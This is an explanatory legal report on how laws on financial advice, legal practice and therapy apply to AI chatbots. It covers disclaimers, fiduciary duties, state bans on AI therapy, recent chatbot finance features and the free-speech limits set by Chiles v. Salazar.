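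Since 2016, North Carolina has exempted websites that generate legal documents from its ban on unlicensed practice if they say that their forms do not replace an attorney. It also sets conditions on quality, requiring that a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed each blank template and that the provider does not disclaim liability to the customer. The liability condition removes much of the legal benefit of small print. The review requirement would be hard to apply to a chatbot, which can write a new document for every user and has no fixed set of templates.

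In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a regulatory "sandbox" to supervise legal services by their results. Approved businesses could offer services that the usual rules would forbid, provided they reported data on harm to customers. A chatbot could fit into such a scheme more easily than into the usual rules, although the customer data would not show costs to non-customers such as Nippon.

Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* proposes judging legal software by what its makers built it to do. Its "uncrossable threshold" is a design principle that limits a system to giving legal information rather than advice, regardless of its disclaimers or accuracy. This approach would remove the Texas exemption for software with disclaimers, but it would keep the distinction between information and advice, along with the risk of withholding correct advice from someone who cannot get it elsewhere.

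Escher and colleagues tested whether chatbots gave legal advice, not whether the advice was good, so a quality standard would need a different kind of test. Lawyers could write cases with known answers, including some in which the right answer is that the dispute is over. For example, they could give the chatbot a signed release and a letter like the one Dela Torre uploaded, then check whether it tells the user that her lawyer is probably right.

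## Financial advice: titles, disclaimers and duties to the client

American law applies a conduct test to investment advice that is narrower than the tests for practising law. The *Investment Advisers Act of 1940* defines an investment adviser as anyone who, "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others" about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. A person or company that meets this definition normally has to register with the SEC or a state. It also owes clients a fiduciary duty, meaning it must advise them with care and not put its own interests ahead of theirs.

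Securities include shares, bonds and investment funds, but not credit cards or household budgets. A chatbot that tells a user which debt to repay first is therefore outside the Act, however personal the answer. The Act also excludes unpaid advice, but the SEC counts almost any economic benefit as compensation. A monthly subscription might therefore qualify even if it also pays for help with recipes, while a free chatbot is a harder case.

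A company can count as an adviser even if advising is not its main business. A treatise chapter by Kirsch and Hanna (2012) covers the factors that show whether someone is in the business of advising: whether they hold themselves out as an adviser, whether they receive special payment for advice, and how specific and regular the advice is. A claim can thus be evidence under a conduct test, as it was in Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI. But a company that regularly sells specific advice on securities can be an adviser without ever calling itself one.

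### Newsletters and *Lowe v. SEC*

The Act excludes some people who would otherwise meet the definition, such as lawyers and accountants whose investment advice is incidental to their work. It also excludes the publishers of genuine newspapers, magazines and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". Of these exclusions, the one for publishers matters most for chatbots.

Christopher Lowe ran an advisory business until the SEC revoked its registration because he had been convicted of misappropriating a client's funds, among other offences. He kept publishing investment newsletters, and the SEC sued to stop him. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the Act's exclusion, so Lowe was not an investment adviser under the Act and did not need to register to publish them. Justice John Paul Stevens read the Act as regulating person-to-person advice,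 not general periodicals, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *Lowe v. Securities and Exchange Commission*.

To qualify, a publication must offer disinterested commentary rather than paid promotion, go to the general public, and appear on a regular schedule rather than whenever the market moves. It may recommend particular shares. "Buy Acme at $12" is therefore unregulated in such a newsletter, but it can be regulated advice when someone says it to a client after looking at that client's savings.

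The internet soon blurred this distinction. In 2000 the SEC sued Yun Soo Oh Park, a stock picker known online as Tokyo Joe, alleging among other things that Park had taken undisclosed payment to promote a company's shares. Park argued that the advice was impersonal and so outside the Act. But subscribers could ask Park questions by email and in a chat room, and a federal judge let the case go ahead.

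### When a chatbot's reply becomes personal advice

Suppose a 58-year-old woman pays $20 a month for a chatbot and has linked it to her brokerage account. Most of her savings are in shares of her employer, Acme. Over one conversation, the replies move from commentary that a newspaper could print to advice about her own shares:

| Chatbot's reply | Whose situation it addresses | Is it advice about securities? |
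|---|---|---|
| "Index funds usually cost less than funds whose managers pick shares." | Anybody's | General commentary |
| "People near retirement often move some money from shares into bonds." | That of people her age | Still general |
| "Acme is 80% of your savings, which is a lot for someone retiring in seven years." | Hers | Arguable |
| "Sell half your Acme shares this month and buy a Treasury bond fund. This is not financial advice." | Hers | Yes |

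Lawyers would argue most about the third reply. It recommends no trade, and the woman could have worked out the percentage herself, but it comments on whether she should hold a particular security. The fourth reply recommends two transactions to one person based on her circumstances.

The definition of an adviser depends on what the adviser does, so the disclaimer at the end of the fourth reply does not settle whether the chatbot's maker is one. At most, it is evidence that the company was not holding itself out as an adviser. The Act also voids any contract term that has a client waive compliance with it, so the company could not avoid the Act through a clause in its terms of use.

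The maker has stronger arguments than pointing to the disclaimer. It could say that the $20 pays for a general assistant and that it is not in the business of advising on securities. These arguments are more convincing for a chatbot that occasionally gets a question about shares than for one with a finance feature that imports brokerage accounts.

The maker of a chatbot could also claim to be a publisher. A magazine may print a table that suggests a mix of shares and bonds for each age, and leave readers to find their own row. But a chatbot finds the row for the user, adjusts it to her account and answers when she asks, so its advice seems to be in neither general nor regular circulation. No court appears to have decided whether the maker of a general chatbot is an investment adviser.

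If a court did decide that, the woman might still recover little. The Supreme Court held in 1979 that clients can use the Act to cancel a contract and get their fees back, but not to claim damages for bad advice. She might get back her $20 a month, but she would have to rely on other laws to recover any loss on the shares. The SEC is mainly responsible for enforcing the Act.

### Titles with conditions attached

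The Act has a title rule as well as a conduct test. A registered adviser may call itself "investment counsel" only if advising is its principal business and a substantial part of that business is continuous advice based on each client's needs. A firm that sells one-off recommendations can comply by using a different title.

The EU treats the word "independent" in a similar way. Under MiFID II, its main law on investment services, a firm that tells clients its advice is independent must assess a sufficient range of products and may not keep commissions from the companies that make them. The firm can avoid both duties by dropping the word, but if it keeps the word, the client gets a different service. The boilerplate objection is therefore weaker against a rule that sets conditions for using a title than against one that only bans the title.

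In the United States, brokers carry out trades and often recommend them, but the Investment Advisers Act excludes brokers whose advice is "solely incidental" to that work and who receive no special payment for it. In June 2019 the SEC adopted Regulation Best Interest, which requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation. The SEC added that brokers who are not also registered as advisers would be presumed to break the rule if they called themselves "adviser" or "advisor". They could still use "financial consultant" or "wealth manager".

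A broker who wanted to keep the old title could register as an adviser and accept the fiduciary duty. Nobody appears to have measured how many did so and how many changed their title instead. The title limit and the duty to act in customers' best interest took effect together in June 2020, so a change in brokers' recommendations after that date could be due to either.

In 2021 the North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators, reported that many of the brokers its members had examined still worked much as they had under the older, weaker standard. The association had wanted a stricter rule, and one year may have been too short for firms to adjust. But if its account is right, the brokers had changed little about their service, and many had changed nothing beyond the required documents.

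A 2005 SEC rule also gave brokers an exemption based on a disclaimer. They could charge ongoing fees instead of commissions without becoming advisers if their advertisements and contracts said prominently that the account was a brokerage account and not an advisory account. Financial planners sued, and in 2007 a federal appeals court struck the rule down because Congress had not given the SEC the power to create that exemption. Firms then had to move about a million accounts either back to commissions or into advisory accounts with a fiduciary duty. Texas's exemption for legal software has lasted longer, partly because the legislature wrote it.

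### What a duty to the client changed in annuity sales

Finance, unlike health and law, has good evidence on what happens when the law imposes a duty on advisers' conduct. The evidence comes from annuities, contracts in which a customer pays an insurer and gets an income later, usually in retirement. Annuities are complicated, and the person recommending one often earns a commission on it.

#### Brokers on either side of a state line

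In *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025) compared individual sales of deferred annuities in American states where courts hold brokers to a fiduciary duty with sales in states where courts do not. They looked at places near state borders, where customers are likely to be similar.

The duty raised the risk-adjusted return on the annuities by a quarter of a percentage point a year. On $100,000 invested for 20 years, a return of 4.25% instead of 4% adds about $10,800. The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%.

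The fall in entry leaves open whether a stricter duty improves advice. A duty can impose fixed costs, such as compliance staff, that push firms out whatever the quality of their advice. It can also make bad advice more expensive to give, for instance because clients can sue over it. If only fixed costs mattered, average quality would depend on which firms happened to leave, and a stricter duty might lower it. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found evidence of both. In their simulations, each further tightening of the duty improved the advice.

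It is unclear whether the fall in the number of firms also reduced the number of customers. Bhattacharya and colleagues reported in an earlier draft that the duty had not reduced the volume of annuities sold. But people who could not find an adviser and bought nothing would be hard to detect in sales records. A good return also does not show that an annuity suited the buyer.

#### The Labor Department's rule

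In *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities, whose value depends on the performance of underlying investments. Insurers typically pay brokers more for selling more expensive annuities. They found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

In 2016 the US Department of Labor moved to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. Egan and colleagues found that sales of high-expense variable annuities then fell by 52%, and that sales overall became more sensitive to expenses. The rule never fully took effect, because a federal appeals court struck it down in March 2018, but insurers and brokers had evidently started to change what they sold in anticipation of it.

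This design is weaker than the comparison across state lines. A national rule applies in every state, so there is no unaffected state to compare with, and other changes in the annuity market could explain part of the fall. The two studies agree on the direction, and both measured what customers bought instead of what brokers called themselves. The Labor Department tried again in 2024, but federal courts in Texas put the new rule on hold before it took effect.

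A duty on advisers is also different from a ban on advice. Boehm modelled how retirees choose annuities and estimated that the losses from a ban would cancel out the gains from removing biased recommendations. Retirees would have to choose on their own, and annuities would become more expensive because a larger share of the remaining buyers would be people who cost the insurer more.

### From brokers to chatbots

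The annuity studies are evidence that rules for advisers can change more than paperwork. A duty triggered by conduct changed which products people bought, even though clients who received better recommendations may never have heard the word "fiduciary". No comparable study exists for the title "adviser", so the evidence does not show how much better a conduct-based rule works than a claim-based one.

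Applying these results to AI takes some caution, because the brokers' problem was a conflict of interest. A language model earns no commission, but if its maker took payment for sending users to particular funds, the maker would have the same reason as a broker to let expensive products be recommended first. A duty of loyalty could discourage this. It would do less about a chatbot that gets a tax rule wrong, because that is a failure of care rather than of loyalty, and the maker loses no money from it until somebody complains.

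The effect on supply may differ too. A local brokerage spreads compliance costs over a few hundred clients, while a large AI company could spread them over millions of subscribers. Losing 16% of entrants might therefore leave plenty of automated advice but fewer companies offering it.

Because developers often give users in every state the same model, researchers could not easily repeat the state-line comparison with chatbots. They could instead compare registered automated advisers with general chatbots.

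### Automated advisers

Robo-advisers, which use an online questionnaire and an algorithm to choose and manage a client's investments, register as investment advisers and owe clients the same fiduciary duty as human advisers. Small ones can register with the SEC through a special route for internet advisers. The SEC tightened this route in 2024, and firms using it must now have a working interactive website through which they advise clients on an ongoing basis. Registered advisers must also keep records and submit to inspections. The firms that the SEC penalised for AI washing in 2024 were registered advisers.

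But the American fiduciary duty relies a good deal on disclosure. An adviser can often keep a conflict of interest if it fully explains the conflict and the client gives informed consent. In 2022 the brokerage Charles Schwab paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over its robo-adviser, which kept part of clients' portfolios in cash. Schwab earned money from that cash, and its own analysis showed that the allocation would leave clients with less under most market conditions. The SEC accused Schwab of misleading clients about this, but did not claim that an adviser may never hold so much cash. If investors take as little notice of such disclosures as they did of the standard warning in the mutual fund experiment, an honest description would have done little to protect Schwab's clients.

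### Chatbots with access to users' accounts

General chatbots now do part of a robo-adviser's job. On 15 May 2026, OpenAI began letting American ChatGPT Pro subscribers connect their financial accounts. Engadget's *ChatGPT will offer personalized financial advice (if you connect your bank account)* reported that the connections run through the company Plaid and reach more than 12,000 financial institutions. It also reported OpenAI's statement that more than 200 million people a month were already asking ChatGPT about money. The Taiwanese news site NOWnews (2026) reported that the cheaper Plus subscription gained the feature on 30 June.

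OpenAI said it had worked with more than 50 finance professionals, but that the product "is not a replacement for professional financial advice", according to Thurrott. ChatGPT cannot see full account numbers or make changes to the accounts. These limits on what the product can do protect users even if they don't read the disclaimer, because a bad answer can lead to a bad trade only if the user acts on it.

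In May, Era launched a connector that lets Anthropic's Claude see a user's finances. Era advertises that it turns financial goals into "automated actions". According to Pulse 2.0, OpenAI has said users may eventually be able to go straight from a recommendation to applying for a credit card or booking a tax professional inside ChatGPT. If OpenAI earned a fee on the card, it would have a broker's conflict of interest, but the Advisers Act would not apply because a credit card is not a security.

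Anthropic added a personal finance feature in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Now Claude can help with your finances too*). Like ChatGPT's, it reads data from users' bank accounts, but the privacy settings differ (Chen, 2026, *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances*).

The Next Web points out that a human financial adviser has to act in a client's best interest and ChatGPT does not, and that OpenAI attaches its disclaimer to "a product experience designed to feel like professional financial advice". That is how things work in practice, but the law is less settled, because the definition of an adviser has no exception for software and OpenAI built this feature, like ChatGPT Health, to take in a user's own records.

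Shannon Reid, president of the brokerage and advisory network Osaic, said there was "no way" she would give her bank details to an "unregulated AI tool" (Cohen, 2026, *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*). Osaic's advisers compete with such tools, so she has a commercial interest in the warning, but an Osaic client does know which regulator to complain to.

### How good is the advice?

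OpenAI tested its models on complex personal finance tasks before releasing the feature. According to Pulse 2.0, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.5 out of 100 and GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 79.0, both better than earlier models. OpenAI has since released stronger models. It is also hard to tell from an average score how harmful a model's mistakes are, because missing a minor tax deduction might lower the score about as much as telling someone to empty a pension early.

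The British consumer group Which? ran a smaller test in November 2025, with 40 questions on money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. One question was how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000, but the allowance for these tax-free savings accounts is £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot answered without correcting the figure, so a user who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules.

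Those models are now a year old, and current ones may well catch the error. The question is useful because it contains a false assumption, as clients' questions often do. Competent advisers check the facts before recommending anything, and a benchmark whose questions are all correctly stated cannot test whether a chatbot does the same. A linked account lets the chatbot see the real balance, which helps with some false assumptions but not with a mistaken belief about the law.

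Neither test measured loyalty to the client, which was the subject of the annuity studies. Researchers could measure it by giving a chatbot several funds that differ in cost, varying which one pays the chatbot's maker a commission, and seeing whether its recommendations change. Egan and colleagues' finding on brokers would be a natural benchmark.

### Where regulators stand

The SEC came close to regulating this kind of steering directly. In July 2023 it proposed rules to stop firms from using predictive data analytics, including AI, to influence investors to the firm's benefit and the investor's detriment, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025). Firms would have had to eliminate or neutralise these conflicts of interest, not just disclose them.

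On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal and 13 others. Its notice, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that any future action in the area will need a new proposal. The rules would have covered only brokers and investment advisers, so they would have applied to a chatbot's maker only if it already counted as one or the other.

Since then the SEC has mostly applied existing rules to firms it already supervises. In July 2026 it created a post for AI and examinations. Nicodemus (2026), in *By creating a new AI and exams position*, saw this as a possible sign of tougher enforcement of the SEC's advertising rule. In October the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for AI guidance, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Law360's *SEC To Check Firms' Preparedness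 For AI Cyberattacks* reported that the SEC also plans to check how well financial firms that use AI are protected against cyberattacks.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, reminded its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. A brokerage is therefore responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but FINRA has no authority over a software company that is not a member.

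In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked SEC Chairman Paul Atkins for the agency's view of advice given by AI agents that trade through brokerages. They want to know who is responsible when such an agent trades. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* reports that they raised both the duties of brokers and "the accountability of AI developers."

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is trying to make more help available while keeping its conduct test. Full regulated advice is too expensive for many people, and fewer than one in ten British adults gets it in a given year. Since April 2026, firms with the FCA's permission have been able to offer "targeted support", which means suggesting the same action to a group of customers in similar circumstances, such as people who hold a lot of cash and no investments. If a chatbot worked from one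 person's bank records, its suggestions would probably be too individual for this category, and its provider would need permission to give full advice if it recommended particular investments.

Under EU law, a recommendation to buy or sell a financial instrument counts as personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the client or bases it on the client's circumstances, unless it goes only to the public. The test resembles the EU's definition of a medicine in that either condition is enough. A firm that says its recommendation is not tailored may therefore still be giving investment advice if it used the client's age, savings and plans to produce it. European regulators' guidance warns that a disclaimer does not change this.

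In March 2025 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, warned consumers that publicly available AI tools are generally not authorised or supervised to give investment advice and have no obligation to act in the consumer's best interest. Under the EU's definition of investment advice, a tool that recommends a particular fund after reading a user's bank account may be giving advice that requires authorisation.

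## Laws that restrict the advice itself, and the free-speech limits on them

A company can generally give personal investment advice if it registers and accepts duties to its clients. Several American states are stricter about therapy. Since 2025 they have barred companies from offering it through AI unless a licensed person conducts it, and a chatbot cannot get a licence.

Laws like these restrict conversation, which raises a constitutional problem in the United States. The problem grew on 31 March 2026, when the Supreme Court held in *Chiles v. Salazar* that what a talk therapist tells a client is speech.

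Ruder counted seven states with bans on AI therapy chatbots by 10 November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The word "ban" fits the laws in Illinois, Rhode Island and Vermont. But Nevada bans only some of these chatbots, Colorado mainly restricts licensed therapists and advertising, and Tennessee restricts only claims.

### Illinois and Nevada

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect on 1 August 2025. Under the act, nobody may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer" therapy to the public in Illinois, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state's professional regulator can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm done.

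The act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" is a very broad word. A general chatbot that talks a man in Chicago through a breathing exercise and asks what set off his last panic attack may well be improving his mental health. The chatbot's maker would answer that it sells a general assistant and does not offer therapy services.

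The Illinois act exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials. Under its definitions, only clergy and other religious leaders can give religious counselling, and only people who have lived through mental illness or addiction can give peer support, so a chatbot that plays a priest is not exempt. An app maker would use the exemption for self-help materials, which applies if they are available to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy".

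That condition adds a claim-based test to a conduct-based law. The act leaves unclear whether an interactive chatbot counts as self-help material, as a printed workbook does. If it does, the chatbot's maker can stay within the law by not calling it therapy. Otherwise, the wording on the app makes little difference.

Illinois law is clearer about licensed therapists. Therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients or detect emotions, and they must approve any treatment plan it drafts. They also need a client's written consent before using AI on recorded or transcribed sessions, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

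The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025), in force since 1 July 2025, has separate rules for claims and conduct. An AI provider may not state or imply that its system is a therapist or can provide professional mental health care, and may not "knowingly cause or program" the system to say so. If a model generates such a claim on its own, the provider might argue that it did not know, but that argument would be weaker after the first complaint.

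Nevada's conduct-based rule covers any AI system "specifically programmed" to do work that would count as professional mental health care if a human did it. An app built to deliver cognitive behavioural therapy fits that description whatever its maker calls it, but a general chatbot probably does not, even if it gives users the same exercises. A maker can therefore avoid the rule by building a general-purpose product, as with intended use in medical device law.

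The Nevada law exempts advertisements and statements about self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care. Read literally, this protects the advertising but leaves open whether a chatbot built specifically for self-help is itself legal. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $15,000, the same as for a person who uses the title "therapist" without a credential.

Nevada also bars public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists and social workers. Clinicians may use AI only for administrative tasks. The law requires the state to publish information on free or low-cost help in a crisis, which at least addresses one reason people turn to chatbots.

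### The other states

Later laws range from near copies of the Illinois act to a rule about advertising. In a survey for the app company Veisund, *State Laws on AI Therapy and Mental-Health Chatbots*, Moen (2026) writes that Rhode Island's law follows the Illinois act almost word for word. Vermont's law has an unusual exception for research approved by an ethics or privacy board, according to DHInsights.

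| State | Date | What companies may not do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | In force July 2025 | Offer AI specifically programmed for mental health care, or claim that AI can provide it | Self-help products that do not purport to be professional care |
| Illinois | In force August 2025 | Provide, advertise or offer therapy through AI | Therapy conducted by a licensed professional; self-help materials |
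| Rhode Island | In force June 2026 | Offer therapy through AI | Therapy conducted by a licensed professional |
| Vermont | Enacted June 2026 | Provide, advertise or offer mental health services through AI | Services from a mental health professional; approved research |
| Tennessee | In force July 2026 | Claim that AI is, or can act as, a qualified mental health professional | None needed for a product that makes no such claim |
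| Colorado | In force August 2026 | Claim that AI provides psychotherapy or the equivalent of a professional's services | Wellness tools with a disclaimer; products the FDA regulates |

Tennessee's law is a single sentence on advertising and other representations, with a $5,000 penalty for each violation. Moen notes that individuals can sue under it through the state's consumer protection act. They cannot sue under the Illinois or Nevada laws, though those laws go much further.

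Colorado's original bill would have barred anyone but a regulated professional from providing, advertising or offering psychotherapy. The official summary of the final act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), contains no such ban. The act instead makes certain claims a deceptive trade practice, including any suggestion that a user's data has the kind of confidentiality a therapist's client would expect.

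Colorado exempts a wellness tool if it does not diagnose or treat mental disorders and clearly discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care. Unlike Texas's exemption for legal software, this one depends on what the product does as well as what it discloses. A journaling app with the right notice would qualify, but no notice would exempt an app that told a user she had bipolar disorder.

The act's strictest rules apply to licensed therapists, who may not let AI talk therapeutically with a client unless they take part in the conversation in real time. The same client can still confide in a wellness chatbot on their own, although Colorado House Democrats announced that the law "makes sure that psychotherapy is human-delivered". The therapist may also recommend a chatbot that meets the conditions for exemption.

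Utah allows mental health chatbots and regulates how they operate, so it is not among Ruder's seven states. According to Moen, a chatbot there must disclose that it is AI before the first use, after a user has been away for seven days, and whenever a user asks. Its supplier may not sell users' health information or what they type, or use their messages to target advertisements. A supplier that files a safety policy gains a defence if the state takes it to court. The ban on selling data restricts what a company does with what users tell it, so a company cannot comply by adding a disclaimer.

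Rules about claims have spread further than bans on the service. Tobey and colleagues found that prohibitions on misrepresenting licensed professional services are common in the twelve state laws on companion chatbots. Moen reports that California's governor vetoed a bill on AI therapy, but AB 489, which restricts only titles and implied licences, became law.

### What app makers did next

Nobody appears to have surveyed how providers responded to these laws, so the evidence is anecdotal. The Associated Press reported several examples in September 2025, weeks after the Illinois act took effect. The therapy app Ash blocked users in Illinois and urged them to email their legislators. Earkick, which had described its chatbot as an "empathetic AI counselor", began calling it a "chatbot for self care". Other companies said they would change nothing until the law was clearer.

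Earkick's response fits the boilerplate objection. The company originally avoided words like "therapist", then adopted them because its users used them and because they helped people find the app in searches. When it dropped them again, it lost some visibility but did not have to change the chatbot.

Ash's maker responded by giving up users in a large state, which contradicts step 1 of the objection, that firms change only the wording. Those users could still open a general chatbot, which neither claims to be a therapist nor is designed for therapy. A law that removes the specialised product but leaves the general one may send people to software whose developers have thought less about suicidal users.

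The law firm HeplerBroom advises businesses to ensure that any company supplying AI for self-help "does not claim to provide mental health services or therapy". This advice is sound under the Illinois exemption, and a company could follow it by editing its website.

Because the laws apply state by state, researchers could measure their effect better than that of most AI rules. They could send the same messages to mental health apps from Illinois and neighbouring Indiana, and record which apps refuse, which have changed their descriptions and which give different answers. Apps that changed nationwide would not show up in this comparison, so researchers would also need archived copies of each app's description and answers from before August 2025.

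### The arguments over bans on AI therapy

The Nevada branch of the National Association of Social Workers campaigned for AB 406. Its *AI regulation in Nevada* argues that AI platforms were offering "therapy" without credentials, oversight or accountability, which endangered both the public and the integrity of licensed professionals. The concern for professionals is partly economic, since the association's members compete with the apps. But the difference in accountability is real, because a client can report a social worker to a board that can end the worker's career and has nowhere comparable to report a chatbot.

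Javier Mabrey, a sponsor of Colorado's law, called AI chatbots "biased, unlicensed tools" in the Colorado House Democrats' announcement and said nobody should use them for therapy without oversight and transparency.

The Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state may be prematurely denying residents a safe and effective treatment. It also objects that legislators first presented AB 406 as a narrow ban on AI counselling in schools. Some evidence supports the point about treatment. In March 2025, Dartmouth researchers reported a 210-person trial of their chatbot Therabot, in which symptoms of depression fell further among users than among people on a waiting list. However, staff monitored the conversations, so the trial provides little evidence about unsupervised apps.

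### New York's S7263

New York's bill on professional advice originally restricted the answers a chatbot could give, but a later version restricts impersonation instead. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) sets out both versions under the same title, which refers to "a chatbot impersonating certain licensed professionals". That title didn't fit the original version, which would have made an operator liable if its chatbot gave a substantive answer reserved to licence holders, even if the chatbot had said plainly that it was a machine.

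The bill also covers many more professions than the therapy laws. The amended version defines its "covered professions" by listing articles of the state's education law, including those on medicine, pharmacy, veterinary medicine, engineering and architecture. Suppose a homeowner asks a chatbot whether it is safe to remove a wall, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. Under the original bill, the homeowner could have argued that this was unlicensed engineering, but the chatbot would probably have to pose as an engineer to violate the amended version.

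The original version would have given operators a reason to make their chatbots refuse such questions, including many the chatbots could answer correctly. The amendment removes most of that risk, but it also removes most of the protection for someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot that makes no claim about what it is.

The Senate amended the bill on 26 May 2026, eight weeks after *Chiles*. The ruling may have influenced the change, but business groups had also been asking for it. LegiScan shows that the bill had also reached third reading in 2025, before going to the Rules Committee that June. It returned to the committee on 5 June 2026, four days after the Assembly companion bill reached third reading.

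### *Chiles v. Salazar*

Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. In 2019 the state barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Chiles challenged the law as it applied to conversations with clients but did not dispute the state's power to ban physical methods such as electric shocks.

Two lower courts upheld the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally. On that view, Colorado needed only a rational reason for it. The Supreme Court reversed them 8–1 and told them to apply a stricter test.

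Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion reasons in four steps:

1. Talking is all that Chiles does with clients, so the law as applied to her regulates speech. Calling the talk "treatment" does not turn it into conduct.
2. The law depends on what she says. Restrictions on content normally face strict scrutiny, which means the state must show that they are narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass.
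3. The law also favours one view. A counsellor may help a gay teenager accept his orientation but may not help him try to change it. Courts almost never allow this.
4. No established exception applies. The law does not require a factual disclosure in commercial speech, and the speech it restricts is not part of some separate unlawful act.

"The First Amendment is no word game," Gorsuch wrote. A legislature cannot escape the Constitution by relabelling speech. Similar reasoning supports conduct-based rules, which apply to a company however it labels its product.

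Colorado also pointed to the long history of medical licensing, informed consent and malpractice law. The majority answered that states began licensing counsellors only in 1976, and that licensing has traditionally dealt with qualifications, not opinions. It distinguished informed consent because it accompanies a physical procedure, and malpractice law because it leaves more room for speech by requiring a patient to prove an injury.

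#### Kagan and Jackson

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but wrote separately that a law that restricts speech on a subject without taking sides would raise "a different and more difficult question". She explained that rules on medical care often have to refer to what a doctor says, and may pose little risk that the government is suppressing ideas it dislikes.

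Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. In her view, Colorado was regulating a treatment that Chiles happened to deliver in words. Standards of care always restrict some viewpoints. For example, a state may forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less. Jackson warned that the ruling might make therapies that consist only of speech "effectively unregulatable".

The majority has an answer for some of Jackson's examples, because a patient harmed by such advice can still sue for malpractice. That answer is less useful to a regulator who wants to stop bad advice before it hurts anyone.

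### What the ruling means for AI therapy laws

Unlike Colorado's conversion therapy law, the Illinois act bars all AI therapy, whatever view the chatbot expresses, and that difference matters to Kagan. The act also resembles a traditional licensing law, because it regulates who is qualified to conduct therapy. But it applies to conversations because of their subject, and the majority described strict scrutiny as the general rule for such laws. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson might accept a more lenient test, but a state would still need two more votes.

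If a chatbot's output counts as speech, the likely positions are:

| Rule | What it restricts | Position after *Chiles* |
|---|---|---|
| No claiming a licence that the chatbot lacks | A false commercial claim | Fairly easy to defend |
| No claiming that AI can do a therapist's work | A claim that may be true | Depends on the evidence |
| No therapy by AI | A subject, whatever the view | Unsettled |
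| No AI therapy that expresses a disfavoured view | One side of a debate | Very hard to defend |

Claim-based rules hold up better against free-speech challenges because fraud has never had full constitutional protection and advertising gets less protection than other speech. Under the Supreme Court's 1980 *Central Hudson* decision, a state may ban misleading advertisements. It may restrict a truthful one only if the restriction directly serves a substantial state interest and goes no further than necessary.

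However, the First Amendment can protect lies that aren't fraud. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming military medals, and refused to treat false statements in general as unprotected. The First Amendment is therefore more likely to protect a surgeon character in a user's hospital drama than Emilie, the "psychiatrist" in Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI, because Emilie discussed an investigator's own symptoms on a commercial platform.

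Tennessee and Nevada also ban claims about what AI is *able* to do. Today a state can call most such claims unproven. But if a company's good trials showed that its chatbot treated depression as well as human therapists, the claim that it is "able to act as a qualified mental health professional" would be closer to the truth. The state would then have to justify suppressing that claim, and the ban would lose the advantage that claim-based rules usually have.

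Some parts of these laws barely involve speech. Illinois's rule against therapists using AI to detect emotions restricts a kind of analysis, and Utah's ban on selling users' messages restricts a sale. A court could apply either one without deciding whether a chatbot can give therapy.

#### Challenges so far

No court appears to have decided a challenge to an AI therapy law under *Chiles*, and the early disputes concern human professionals. Notice & Comment's *Chiles v. Salazar* considers what the ruling means for malpractice suits and disciplinary hearings, and notes that the Court's main earlier case on professional speech did not involve talk therapy.

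*Brokamp v. District of Columbia* may be the most relevant case. Edwards (2026), a lawyer addressing nursing regulators, describes it as "*Chiles* applied to licensure". Elizabeth Brokamp, a counsellor licensed in Virginia, wanted to talk to clients in Washington by video without a licence there. If a city cannot require a licence for conversation alone, Illinois will find it harder to require that a licensed person conduct every therapeutic conversation.

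Colorado conceded in *Chiles* that life coaches and other people without licences could lawfully give the advice it had forbidden counsellors to give. A chatbot company could use a similar concession to ask why software may not say what any unlicensed person may say. A state could reply that one faulty model can repeat a mistake to millions of people, while a life coach talks to a few dozen clients.

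#### Lawsuits by injured users

Private plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. Damages claims are less vulnerable than bans under *Chiles*, because the plaintiff must prove an injury, and the majority relied on that requirement to distinguish malpractice from Colorado's law.

A traditional malpractice claim, as Jackson's dissent describes it, requires a professional relationship with the patient, a departure from the standard of care, and harm. Calling ChatGPT's advice unlicensed medicine does not by itself establish these elements, and OpenAI can say that it has no patients. A plaintiff might do better by claiming that the product was defective or that OpenAI was negligent in releasing it, since neither claim depends on treating a chatbot as a doctor. The insurer in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* faces a similar difficulty with its claim of unlicensed legal practice.

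### Is a chatbot's reply anyone's speech?

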